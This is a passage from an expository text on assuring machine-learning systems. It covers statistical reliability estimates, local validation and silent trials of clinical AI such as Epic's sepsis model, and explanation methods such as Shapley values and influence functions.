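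By one calculation, 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, a contributor asks why the fleet should be so small, since 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. This is correct, but a fleet of that size would probably consist of customers' cars, so the public would be exposed to the risk while the developer was still measuring it. The developer would also have to leave the software unchanged for 14 years or show after each update that the earlier miles still count.

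### Building a rate from small cells

Since direct trials are expensive, researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Zhao, Huang and colleagues estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong. They use the same weighted sum as in the freight-yard example, but with thousands of tiny regions of the input space in place of day and night.

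1. *Partition the input space.* The team divides all possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. To choose the size, it measures how close together two examples with different answers ever come. In their main worked example, with inputs that are points in a square, that distance leads to a grid of 250 by 250 cells.
2. *Estimate the profile.* The team fits a smooth curve to data from operation and reads off how likely the next input is to fall in each cell. It does not need to label these data, so a user organisation could supply them from ordinary logs.
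3. *Estimate the failure rate of each cell.* The team draws random inputs from the cell and counts the model's errors. If the cell contains a labelled example, that label is the correct answer. If the cell is empty, the team uses the answer that the model itself gives most often there. If it contains examples with conflicting labels, the team assumes that the model always fails.
4. *Add up.* The team multiplies each cell's failure rate by its probability, sums the results and calculates an upper confidence bound.

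A photograph has far too many possible values for such a grid, so the team trains a second network to compress each image into a few numbers (8 or 16 in the experiments) and estimates the profile from those. The team then tests small disturbances around a random sample of images and takes a weighted average of the results.

To relate this figure to the whole system, the team looks for hazards with guidewords and draws a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to an accident. The team then works down the tree from a tolerable accident rate to find the highest acceptable misclassification rate. Only dangerous errors, such as reading a red light as green, need to count towards this limit. In the safety case, the team argues that the estimated rate is below the limit and lists each assumption of the method as a claim that needs its own support.

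Dong and colleagues worked through these steps for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. In their fault tree, a misclassified object can lead to the vehicle getting too close to the equipment. They wanted to set the tolerable rate by comparison with human divers and remote operators, but expected that data on human performance might be lacking. They give no numerical target and ask manufacturers, operators and users to collect these data. The developer therefore needs the users' records for the target as well as for the profile.

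### Results and assumptions

The table compares the estimated failure rates with ordinary test error, the share of held-out examples that the model gets wrong. *Adversarial training* means training on images that an algorithm has altered to fool the model.

| Data and model | Ordinary test error | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Points in a square, sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
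| Points in a square, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits, normal training | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.018% |
| Small photographs, normal training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For the small photographs, adversarial training nearly doubles the test error but cuts the estimated failure rate by more than two-thirds, because the normally trained model often fails on slightly disturbed images. The estimated failure rate is the better guide for choosing between the models only if such disturbances occur in use.

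The estimates for the points in a square are probably too low. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the models' resistance to small disturbances. But the method assumes that the data follow the operational profile. If the test examples do too, ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of the same failure rate, and the two figures should roughly agree. They differ by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data and only 1.5 for the dense data. This pattern would be expected if the method missed errors in empty cells, where its rule treats a model that is consistently wrong as making no errors.

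The published upper bounds also don't match the printed variances. For the main example, Dong and colleagues report a 97.5 percent bound of 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 percent. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, so the printed variance of 0.000004 should give a bound of about 0.9 percent. The published bounds fit the formula only if the figures printed as variances are standard deviations.

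Dong and colleagues show the failure rates for their robots as graphs. Adversarial training lowered the estimated rate for the underwater vehicle's detector, which recognises six kinds of object. On a real wheeled robot that reads five kinds of sign, the same training cut the detector's mean average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warn that such a large loss may make the system less reliable overall. Their last case is CORONET, a tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. It has only 11 inputs, so they could compare their method with 100,000 plain random samples, and the two gave equivalent estimates. This is the best check in the study, but CORONET is a much simpler model than an image network.

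Seven assumptions support the method. The developer can examine most of them, but not the one about the profile.

| Assumption | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Examples with different correct answers are always some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | Developer, as more labelled data arrive |
| The data follow the operational profile | User organisation |
| All inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct answer | Developer, with domain experts |
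| The model does better than guessing in every cell | Developer, by having people label samples from empty cells |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Both, from data on lighting, sensors and similar conditions |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | Hard for anyone to justify |
| With images, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample | Developer |

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the profile often fails, because developers usually collect balanced training data so that the model learns rare cases as well as common ones. They suggest adjusting the data with historical records or expert knowledge. They also accept that the independence assumption is hard to justify, but keep it mainly because it makes the calculation possible.

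### Uncertain profiles and incomplete logs

Work from 2025 and 2026 deals more directly with an operational profile that nobody knows exactly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies such profiles to language models. Zhao reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two tasks substantially changed the model's estimated reliability, although the mixes were illustrative and not measured from real use.

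*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends the idea to several language models working together. It combines test results for each model with a usage log and the rules by which the system merges their answers. It replaces the single profile with a range that narrows as the log grows. Suppose the freight yard has a log of 20 obstacles, including one at night. With a common setting of the method, the expected night share is between 4.5 and 13.6 percent, so the yard cannot tell whether it meets the 9 percent limit. If a log of 100 obstacles includes five at night, the range is 4.9 to 6.9 percent, which is under the limit, though chance variation in the log adds some uncertainty.

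The log also has to contain the right details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned movement or intervenes. A log may record that the monitor was wrong without recording whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad show that even if an assessor makes pessimistic assumptions about the missing detail, the resulting claim can still be dangerously optimistic.

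If the monitor intervenes and the car brakes safely, even a detailed log is not enough to tell whether the car needed to brake. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually by simulation. A fleet operator that wants a trustworthy failure rate therefore has to save the sensor data from before each intervention, and the developer has to specify this requirement before the fleet starts work.

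### Do such numbers belong in a safety case?

Engineers have argued for decades about whether such estimates are possible. Butler and Finelli hold that statistical methods cannot produce a meaningful failure rate for life-critical software. In their view, software is either correct or incorrect because it does not wear out, and its failures look random only because of the inputs it receives. Any method that arrives at an extremely low failure rate without an impossible amount of testing must rely partly on assumptions, which a reader who sees the figure in the safety case may overlook.

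The National Academies worry instead that averages give too little weight to rare events. A detector can have a very low overall failure rate and still be dangerous at night. They want developers to divide the task into scenarios, and they call for research on keeping the risk tolerable across a range of scenario frequencies. For the freight yards, this could mean requiring a failure rate of 0.001 at night as well as by day. The claim would then hold at both yards and the limit on night work would be unnecessary, but the developer would have to reduce the detector's failure rate at night tenfold.

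In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers need a figure for software reliability to show that they have reduced the whole system's risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Ashmore accepts that this isn't always practical and that standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini, although they doubt extreme claims about reliability, also think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when the rest of the risk analysis uses them. Engineers can't use a fault tree that includes software to calculate the probability of an accident unless they have a figure for the software.

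Dong and colleagues consider their estimate more trustworthy than an ordinary accuracy test because it draws on more test cases and reflects how people will use the model. They also doubt that any equally rigorous method relies on weaker assumptions. Zhao, a co-author of that work, says that reliability claims should complement separate safety arguments, not replace them. Zhao recommends that each claim specify the users, the unit of use, the failures that count, the confidence level and the changes that require a new assessment.

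The two sides largely agree about the extremes. Few would object to a failure rate of 0.001 backed by 2,995 independent trials on the customer's own profile, and neither side thinks that testing alone can establish one failure in a billion hours. They disagree about the range in between, where a method such as Dong and colleagues' adds assumptions to a limited number of tests. Dong and colleagues' own results are a reason for caution, since the estimate was up to ten times lower than the plain test error even on simple two-dimensional data. A developer who uses such an estimate should report the plain test error next to it and explain any large difference. The user organisation should ask for the failure rate in each condition, because it cannot adjust a single overall rate to its own site.

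## Validating the model for its purpose and at the place of use

In *developer validation*, the developer shows that a model suits its stated purpose, and in *local validation*, the user organisation shows that the model works on its own patients, tracks or plant. Both are needed because even a carefully estimated failure rate does not show that a model helps with the task people bought it for, or that it will perform as well at a new site.

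Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows the danger of relying on evidence from another setting. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and argued to regulators that its success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

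### What the developer has to show

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2017) divides the clinical evaluation of medical software into three parts, which the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) summarises in plain language. The table shows how each part applies to a sepsis alarm and gives a typical study for each.

| Part | Question for a sepsis alarm | Typical study |
|---|---|---|
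| Valid clinical association | Does a score of this kind have a real connection with sepsis? | Review of published research, or new analysis of patient records |
| Analytical validation | Does the software turn its inputs into the right score, reliably? | Tests on held-out records with known answers, including records with missing or faulty inputs |
| Clinical validation | Does the alarm identify sepsis early enough in the intended patients? | Study at hospitals that supplied no training data, preferably on new patients |

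Analytical validation largely overlaps with what engineers call verification. A sepsis alarm can pass analytical validation and still fail clinically. Suppose its model uses antibiotic orders as an input. Patients who receive antibiotics do have sepsis more often, and the software may calculate every score correctly. But the score rises after a doctor already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns nothing new from the alarm.

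European Commission guidance follows almost the same sequence. The US FDA withdrew its version of the IMDRF guidance in January 2026, according to *SaMD Clinical Evaluation* (Chen, 2026).

Clinical validation can provide weak or strong evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of models that help choose heart drugs, sets out a sequence of studies. The developer tests the model on past records, then on records from other places and later periods. Next, the model runs on new patients without anyone seeing its output. A small study then examines how clinicians use it, and a randomised trial compares care with and without it, followed by continued surveillance. The earlier studies measure accuracy, and only the randomised trial gives strong evidence that patients do better because of the model.

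Few developers publish evidence from the later stages. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. For 28 of the 34, the main result was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Only three trials measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Nine reported any results by subgroup.

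These counts are probably too low, because the researchers found trials only through links in the FDA's own summaries. They also point out that the FDA holds unpublished evidence. Hospitals can't inspect it, so they have little to go on when judging whether a device will help their patients. Most of these devices reached the market by a route that requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, which may also have had little clinical evidence.

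In Great Britain, independent Approved Bodies must review the clinical evidence, risk management and instructions for medium-risk and high-risk devices, according to *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), a government background paper. Manufacturers of low-risk devices declare their own compliance. Neither route involves a test at each hospital that later buys the product.

### A silent trial on local data

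McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, call the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap. Their remedy is the *silent trial*, also called shadow mode, in which the model runs in its intended setting but its output does not affect anyone's care. A hospital could conduct one as follows:

1. The hospital writes down what counts as a case, how early an alarm must come, how many alarms staff can handle and how many misses it will accept. If it waits until the results are in, people can adjust the standard to fit them.
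2. The model scores live patients, and the hospital stores the scores where clinicians cannot see them. Staff also record how often inputs arrive late or not at all, and how often the model scores patients outside its intended use.
3. Analysts compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Clinicians read a sample of the records, including some for patients who triggered no alarm, because labels taken from a database can be wrong.
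4. For each possible threshold, analysts calculate the share of cases caught, the share of alarms that are right, the number of alarms a day and the warning time. The hospital then chooses a threshold that suits the planned response. A quick check by a nurse can tolerate more false alarms than an automatic order for antibiotics.
5. Analysts repeat the calculation for each ward and patient group and report how many cases each result rests on.
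6. A named committee accepts the model, accepts it for some wards only, asks the developer for changes or rejects it.

The scores have to stay hidden because an alarm can change the outcome that analysts use to judge it. A common definition of sepsis requires a body fluid culture and antibiotics together with signs of organ failure. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, a doubtful case can meet the definition and make the alarm look correct. An alarm can also lead to early treatment that prevents organ failure, which makes a useful alarm look false.

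A railway could use the same procedure for a model that finds cracks in rails. The model would run on inspection trains while crews examined the track as before, and engineers would recheck some stretches where neither had reported a fault. Rarer hazards, such as a person on the line, might not occur even in months of silent running. The railway would have to stage them with dummies, and the results would depend on how realistic the staging was.

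Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, ran a large silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model before considering it for clinical use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Epic supplied the model's design, and the hospital group trained it on about 250,000 of its own earlier patient visits. From March to August 2024, the model scored patients every 15 minutes in nine hospitals, across 198,494 visits.

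The researchers compared the scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition clinical researchers mostly use (2.9 percent of visits met it). It was 0.94 under the definition behind American hospital quality reports (1.2 percent) and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance (2.0 percent). But at any given threshold, the share of alarms that were correct was highest under Sepsis-3. A hospital that chose its definition after seeing these figures could pick the one that made the model look best.

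At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms under Sepsis-3, the model caught 82 percent of cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It also flagged 21 percent of all visits, and only 11 percent of the flagged patients had or developed sepsis. Across the nine hospitals, it flagged about 250 patients a day, of whom about 29 were septic. The model ranked patients best in emergency departments (0.90 for sepsis within eight hours), less well on wards (0.82) and worst in intensive care (0.76), where almost everyone is very ill. These results might justify using the alarm only in emergency departments.

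Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did about as well when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised the sepsis. But when they dropped scores from after the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although a separate measure of precision improved. They also confirmed their database labels by reading only 35 records, a small sample for nearly 200,000 visits.

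Most published silent trials are less thorough. Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed 75 of them in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians on site found to be true. No formal guidelines exist for such trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden, a co-author of the review, says the team would like silent trials to become mandatory. McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration that is writing guidance for silent trials.

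A silent trial can also supply evidence for a hospital's own safety case. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a trial that ran an X-ray model in shadow mode in the NHS and used the results to choose the model's settings and prepare the safety case that DCB0160 requires. But a silent trial cannot show whether staff will respond to alarms or whether patients will benefit, because staff don't see the alarms. The hospital has to test both in a limited live introduction, and then keep checking.

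### One alarm, two hospitals

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a hypothetical alarm has a *sensitivity* of 80 percent, so it catches 80 of every 100 patients who have the condition, and a *specificity* of 90 percent, so it falsely flags 10 of every 100 patients who don't. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
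|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the condition | 5% | 2% |
| Patients with the condition | 50 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 40 | 16 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 95 | 98 |
| All alarms | 135 | 114 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 30% | 14% |

The last row is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV. If *π* is the share of patients with the condition, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

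$$\text{PPV}=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

Both hospitals use the same model. Staff at Hospital A check between three and four alarms for each patient they find, while staff at Hospital B check about seven and may start to ignore them. A developer that validated the alarm at Hospital A could truthfully advertise a PPV of 30 percent, but the PPV at Hospital B would be less than half that.

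Hospital B would need a specificity of about 96 percent, with no loss of sensitivity, to match Hospital A. The hospital can raise specificity by raising the alarm threshold, but the alarm will miss more patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does and how much time staff have. The developer doesn't know either of these.

A hospital can skip the silent trial and enter its own rate of sepsis into the formula with the developer's sensitivity and specificity only if those two figures stay the same from one hospital to the next. The figures for Epic's sepsis model differed between hospitals.

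### The Epic sepsis model since 2021

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient visits to three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside the company had published a validation.

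In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at their own medical centre in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7 percent) involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* compares the AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and related studies with the 0.63 that the Michigan researchers measured. At the threshold their hospital used, which was within Epic's recommended range, the alarm missed 67 percent of the septic patients. It also went off for 18 percent of all patients, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. The alarm added little to ordinary care, because only 7 percent of the septic patients were both flagged by the model and not treated promptly by clinicians.

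Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital must do before it uses the model. The company said the Michigan threshold was relatively low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and that a higher threshold with fewer false alarms would suit ward doctors and nurses better. It also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see the formula, the inputs and accuracy figures.

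The reply on thresholds is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67 percent of septic patients it already missed. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, so the choice of threshold cannot explain the value of 0.63. A difference in how sepsis was defined explains the gap better. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Epic had therefore validated its model against a definition that did not suit the model's purpose.

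Using antibiotics as an input may also have contributed. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the first version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began. Explanations of a model's output can help reveal this kind of dependence. The first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

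All this concerns the first version of Epic's sepsis model. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the first version. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a 2026 analysis that combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. Epic responded that most of these studies concerned first-generation models.

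Tests of the second version have been more favourable. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi, who measured an AUROC of 0.90 in one hospital's emergency department, compared with 0.77 for the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 visits to four health systems, and the new version outperformed the old one at all four. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of the septic patients it could score.

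| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

MetroHealth had less than half Michigan's rate of sepsis, but a higher share of its alarms were correct because the model's specificity was 96 percent there and 83 percent at Michigan. This is the opposite of what the invented example would lead one to expect. The researchers suggest that the model detects infections caught outside hospital more easily than those that develop during a long stay, which are common at large referral centres such as Michigan's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would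 have caught well under 60 percent of its cases.

The last row matters as much as the accuracy figures. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of all septic patients at Michigan. An alarm that catches 60 percent of the rest therefore catches about 42 percent of all septic patients. A hospital could raise that share by taking blood samples sooner, which the developer cannot do.

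The study has limits. Clinicians could see the alarms, so some alarms may have led to the tests and treatment that define a sepsis case. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alarms for care. All four sites had trained the model on their own records, so the results do not show how it performs without local training. The study did not examine whether fewer patients died. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests the Epic model improves outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44 percent. They warn that staff may have started to record milder cases, which would make survival appear to improve.

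### Can small organisations do this?

Many hospitals install sepsis tools without any validation of their own. Part of the reason is a shortage of analysts, but small hospitals also have too few patients. To measure a sensitivity of around 80 percent to within 5 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence, a hospital needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.8\times 0.2}{0.05^2}\approx 246$$

patients who have the condition. Hospital A would have to follow about 4,900 patients to find them, and Hospital B about 12,300. A group that makes up a tenth of the cases would contribute only 25, and the result for that group would be uncertain by about 16 points either way.

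The Mass General Brigham trial included two critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly rural American hospitals. Together they had 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months under the broadest of the three definitions, and 19 under the narrowest. If the two were the same size, each would need more than two years to reach 246 cases even under the broadest definition. By then, the model or the hospital's routines might well have changed.

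*Shared testing* is one answer. The two small hospitals had a result only because they belonged to a large group with its own analysts, but independent hospitals could also cooperate. In the study of four health systems, each site analysed its own data by a common method, and the researchers combined the results without moving patient records. A regional service could do the same for dozens of small hospitals. The hospitals would have to be alike, because the figures for Michigan and MetroHealth show that an average over unlike hospitals would be very misleading.

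A hospital could also rely on *third-party assurance*, in which outsiders examine both the system and how people built and introduced it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard procedure because many organisations lack the resources to design their own. The assessor works out who is responsible for what at each stage, interviews everyone from managers to end users, rates the work against a table of good practice and writes a report with recommendations. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from an audit, which usually happens after a system is in use and looks for failures to comply.

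The researchers tried the procedure on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They report early signs that it is usable and finds real problems. However, neither tool resembles a medical alarm, and the people who applied the procedure had also designed it. Outside assessors have fewer conflicts of interest than the developer, but they may not get access to important data. They are also limited to the local evidence that exists, so if a hospital has recorded 51 cases of sepsis, they can't test the model on any more than that.

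The remaining option is to use *evidence from the vendor*. In an editorial accompanying the Michigan study, experts from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente argued that health systems should employ data scientists to test models locally. They expected local testing to become impossible for some complex models, which would give developers a greater duty to publish their results and the settings behind them, or to provide code and data on request. Epic's record is mixed. Its figures for the first version were far above Michigan's, but its range of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version was close to what the four health systems measured.

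A small hospital should therefore ask the vendor for results from hospitals of similar size with similar patients, along with the definition of a case, the threshold, the share of alarms that were correct and which patients were excluded. It can then run a short silent trial to check what can be measured quickly. After 1,000 patients, Hospital B would know its alarm load to within about 2 percentage points, without waiting to learn who had the condition. It would also know whether laboratory results reach the model in time. It would have only about 20 cases, far too few to confirm the sensitivity, so it would still depend on the vendor or other hospitals for that.

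## Using explanations to build and to operate the model

A silent trial can show that an alarm works worse on one ward than on another, but not why. *Explanation methods*, which come from the field of *explainable AI* (XAI), help answer that question by showing what a model's output depends on. A developer can use them to find out that a model relies on the wrong information, and an operator can use them to decide whether to act on a single output. The evidence for their use by developers comes mostly from worked examples. Researchers have tested their use by operators in controlled experiments, and many of the results are discouraging.

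### Who needs an explanation, and when

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability in Issue 02 of its concept paper. *Development and post-operation explainability* is for the engineers who build a system, the authorities that certify it and the investigators who examine it after an accident. They want details of how the model works, including where it performs poorly and whether its training data have biased it. *Operational explainability* is for the pilot or air traffic controller, who needs to anticipate what the system will do and judge whether a particular output is appropriate.

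How much explanation the operator needs depends on the system's level in EASA's classification. A display aid (Level 1A) requires no new explanations, but an advisory system (Level 1B) does, because the pilot has to decide whether to follow its advice. At Level 2, designers have to weigh the detail of an explanation against the effort of reading it. At Level 3B there is no operator, but engineers and investigators still need explanations.

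In the proposed Issue 03, EASA (2026) extends its guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) concerns such a model and counts three kinds of explainability in EASA's scheme, because it separates the needs of developers from those of the people who later govern and maintain the system.

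*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists in more detail who needs which explanations. It distinguishes a *global* explanation, which covers the whole model, from a *local* one, which covers a single output. The table adapts this scheme.

| Who | When | Kind | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Before approval | Global | Confidence, checking compliance |
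| Developer | Before release | Global | Confidence, showing compliance, improvement |
| Operator with expertise, such as a clinician | During the decision | Both | Deciding whether to accept the output |
| Consumer, such as a car driver | During use | Local | Consent and control |
| Person affected, such as a patient | During the decision or afterwards | Local | Challenging the decision |
| Accident investigator | After the event | Both | Finding out what happened, improvement |

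This scheme has no row for the user organisation. Jia and colleagues partly fill the gap by listing hospital managers among the people who need explanations when a model is validated. A manager who decides whether to buy a model needs much the same global explanation as the regulator.

McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers of highly automated cars could use an explanation at the moment of a decision. They suggest that using a more powerful model in such a car may be justifiable, provided investigators can still examine it after an incident.

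### How the main methods work

*Interpretable models* are simple enough for people to read directly. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the inputs. The explanation is exact because it is the model itself. However, Jia and colleagues warn that even these models become hard to follow when they have too many inputs or very different kinds of input.

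To explain a model that people can't interpret directly, such as a large neural network, developers use *post-hoc* methods, which produce an explanation after training. The most popular type, *feature importance*, scores each input by its effect on the output. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for inputs close to the case being explained. Another uses *Shapley values*, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players, and treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

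Suppose that a sepsis alarm has two inputs, the patient's temperature and whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. For one patient, the (invented) predictions are as follows:

| Inputs available | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Temperature only | 20% |
| Antibiotic order only | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

Together, the two inputs raise the risk by 50 percentage points. If the temperature comes first, it adds 10 points and the antibiotic order then adds 40. If the antibiotic order comes first, it adds 20 points and the temperature then adds 30. The Shapley value of each input is its average over the two orders, which is 20 points for the temperature and 30 for the antibiotic order. The general formula is

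$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is a group of inputs that does not include input *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only that group is available. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The number of possible groups doubles with every added input, so a model with 25 inputs has more than 33 million. In practice, developers use approximations such as SHAP. They also have to choose what to substitute for a missing input, and that choice can change the result.

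The same pattern in many patients would suggest that the alarm relies on doctors' suspicions, as Epic's first sepsis model seems to have done. Only a test on scores from before treatment could confirm this.

*Saliency maps*, the equivalent for images, highlight the pixels that most affect the output, for instance by calculating how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output. The highlighted area may not match anything a radiologist would recognise. DeepLIFT, a related method for neural networks, compares the activity of each neuron with its activity for a chosen reference input, such as a black image, and traces the differences back to the inputs.

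A *counterfactual explanation* is a version of a case, altered so that the model gives a different answer. A useful one changes few inputs, by small amounts, and uses only values that could occur in reality. Developers usually generate several, because more than one set of changes may lead to the different answer.

*Influential training cases* are the examples that did most to shape a prediction. The obvious way to find them is to remove one example, retrain the model and look for a change, but repeating this for thousands of examples takes too long. *Influence functions* estimate the effect without retraining:

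$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

In this formula, *L* measures the model's error on one case, *θ̂* is the trained parameters, and each ∇ term describes how the error on a case changes as the parameters change. *H* describes how sharply the total training error curves around *θ̂*. If the result is positive, giving more weight to training case *z* would increase the error on the test case, so *z* harms that prediction.

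### Predicting when a patient can come off a ventilator

Jia and colleagues used several of these methods on one model. Patients in intensive care who cannot breathe unaided have a tube in the windpipe that connects them to a ventilator. Doctors who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long causes unnecessary discomfort and prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The researchers trained models on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to predict whether a patient would be ready to have the tube removed in the next hour. The 25 inputs include age, heart rate, level of sedation and ventilator settings.

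Their safety requirement is that the prediction of readiness should be "timely". They set no limit on how early or late it may be, so a tester could not verify the model against this requirement as it stands. They compared six types of model by AUROC instead:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
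| Ordinary neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.748 |

Given one patient who is ready and one who is not, the convolutional network ranks them in the wrong order about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for logistic regression. The researchers chose the network for its performance and used post-hoc methods to explain it.

The researchers used influence functions to decide whether to train on data from patients whose breathing tube had to go back in within 48 hours of removal. The records show these patients coming off the ventilator, but some of them may not have been ready. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and the accuracy hardly changed. They then examined a test patient whom only the network trained with the failed removals wrongly predicted to be ready. Three of the 15 training cases that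 did most to worsen this prediction were failed removals, and the most influential data from such patients worsened it on balance. The researchers therefore left this group out. The decision is plausible, but the evidence from influence functions concerns a single test patient. It would have been more convincing to compare how often each network wrongly predicted readiness across the whole test set.

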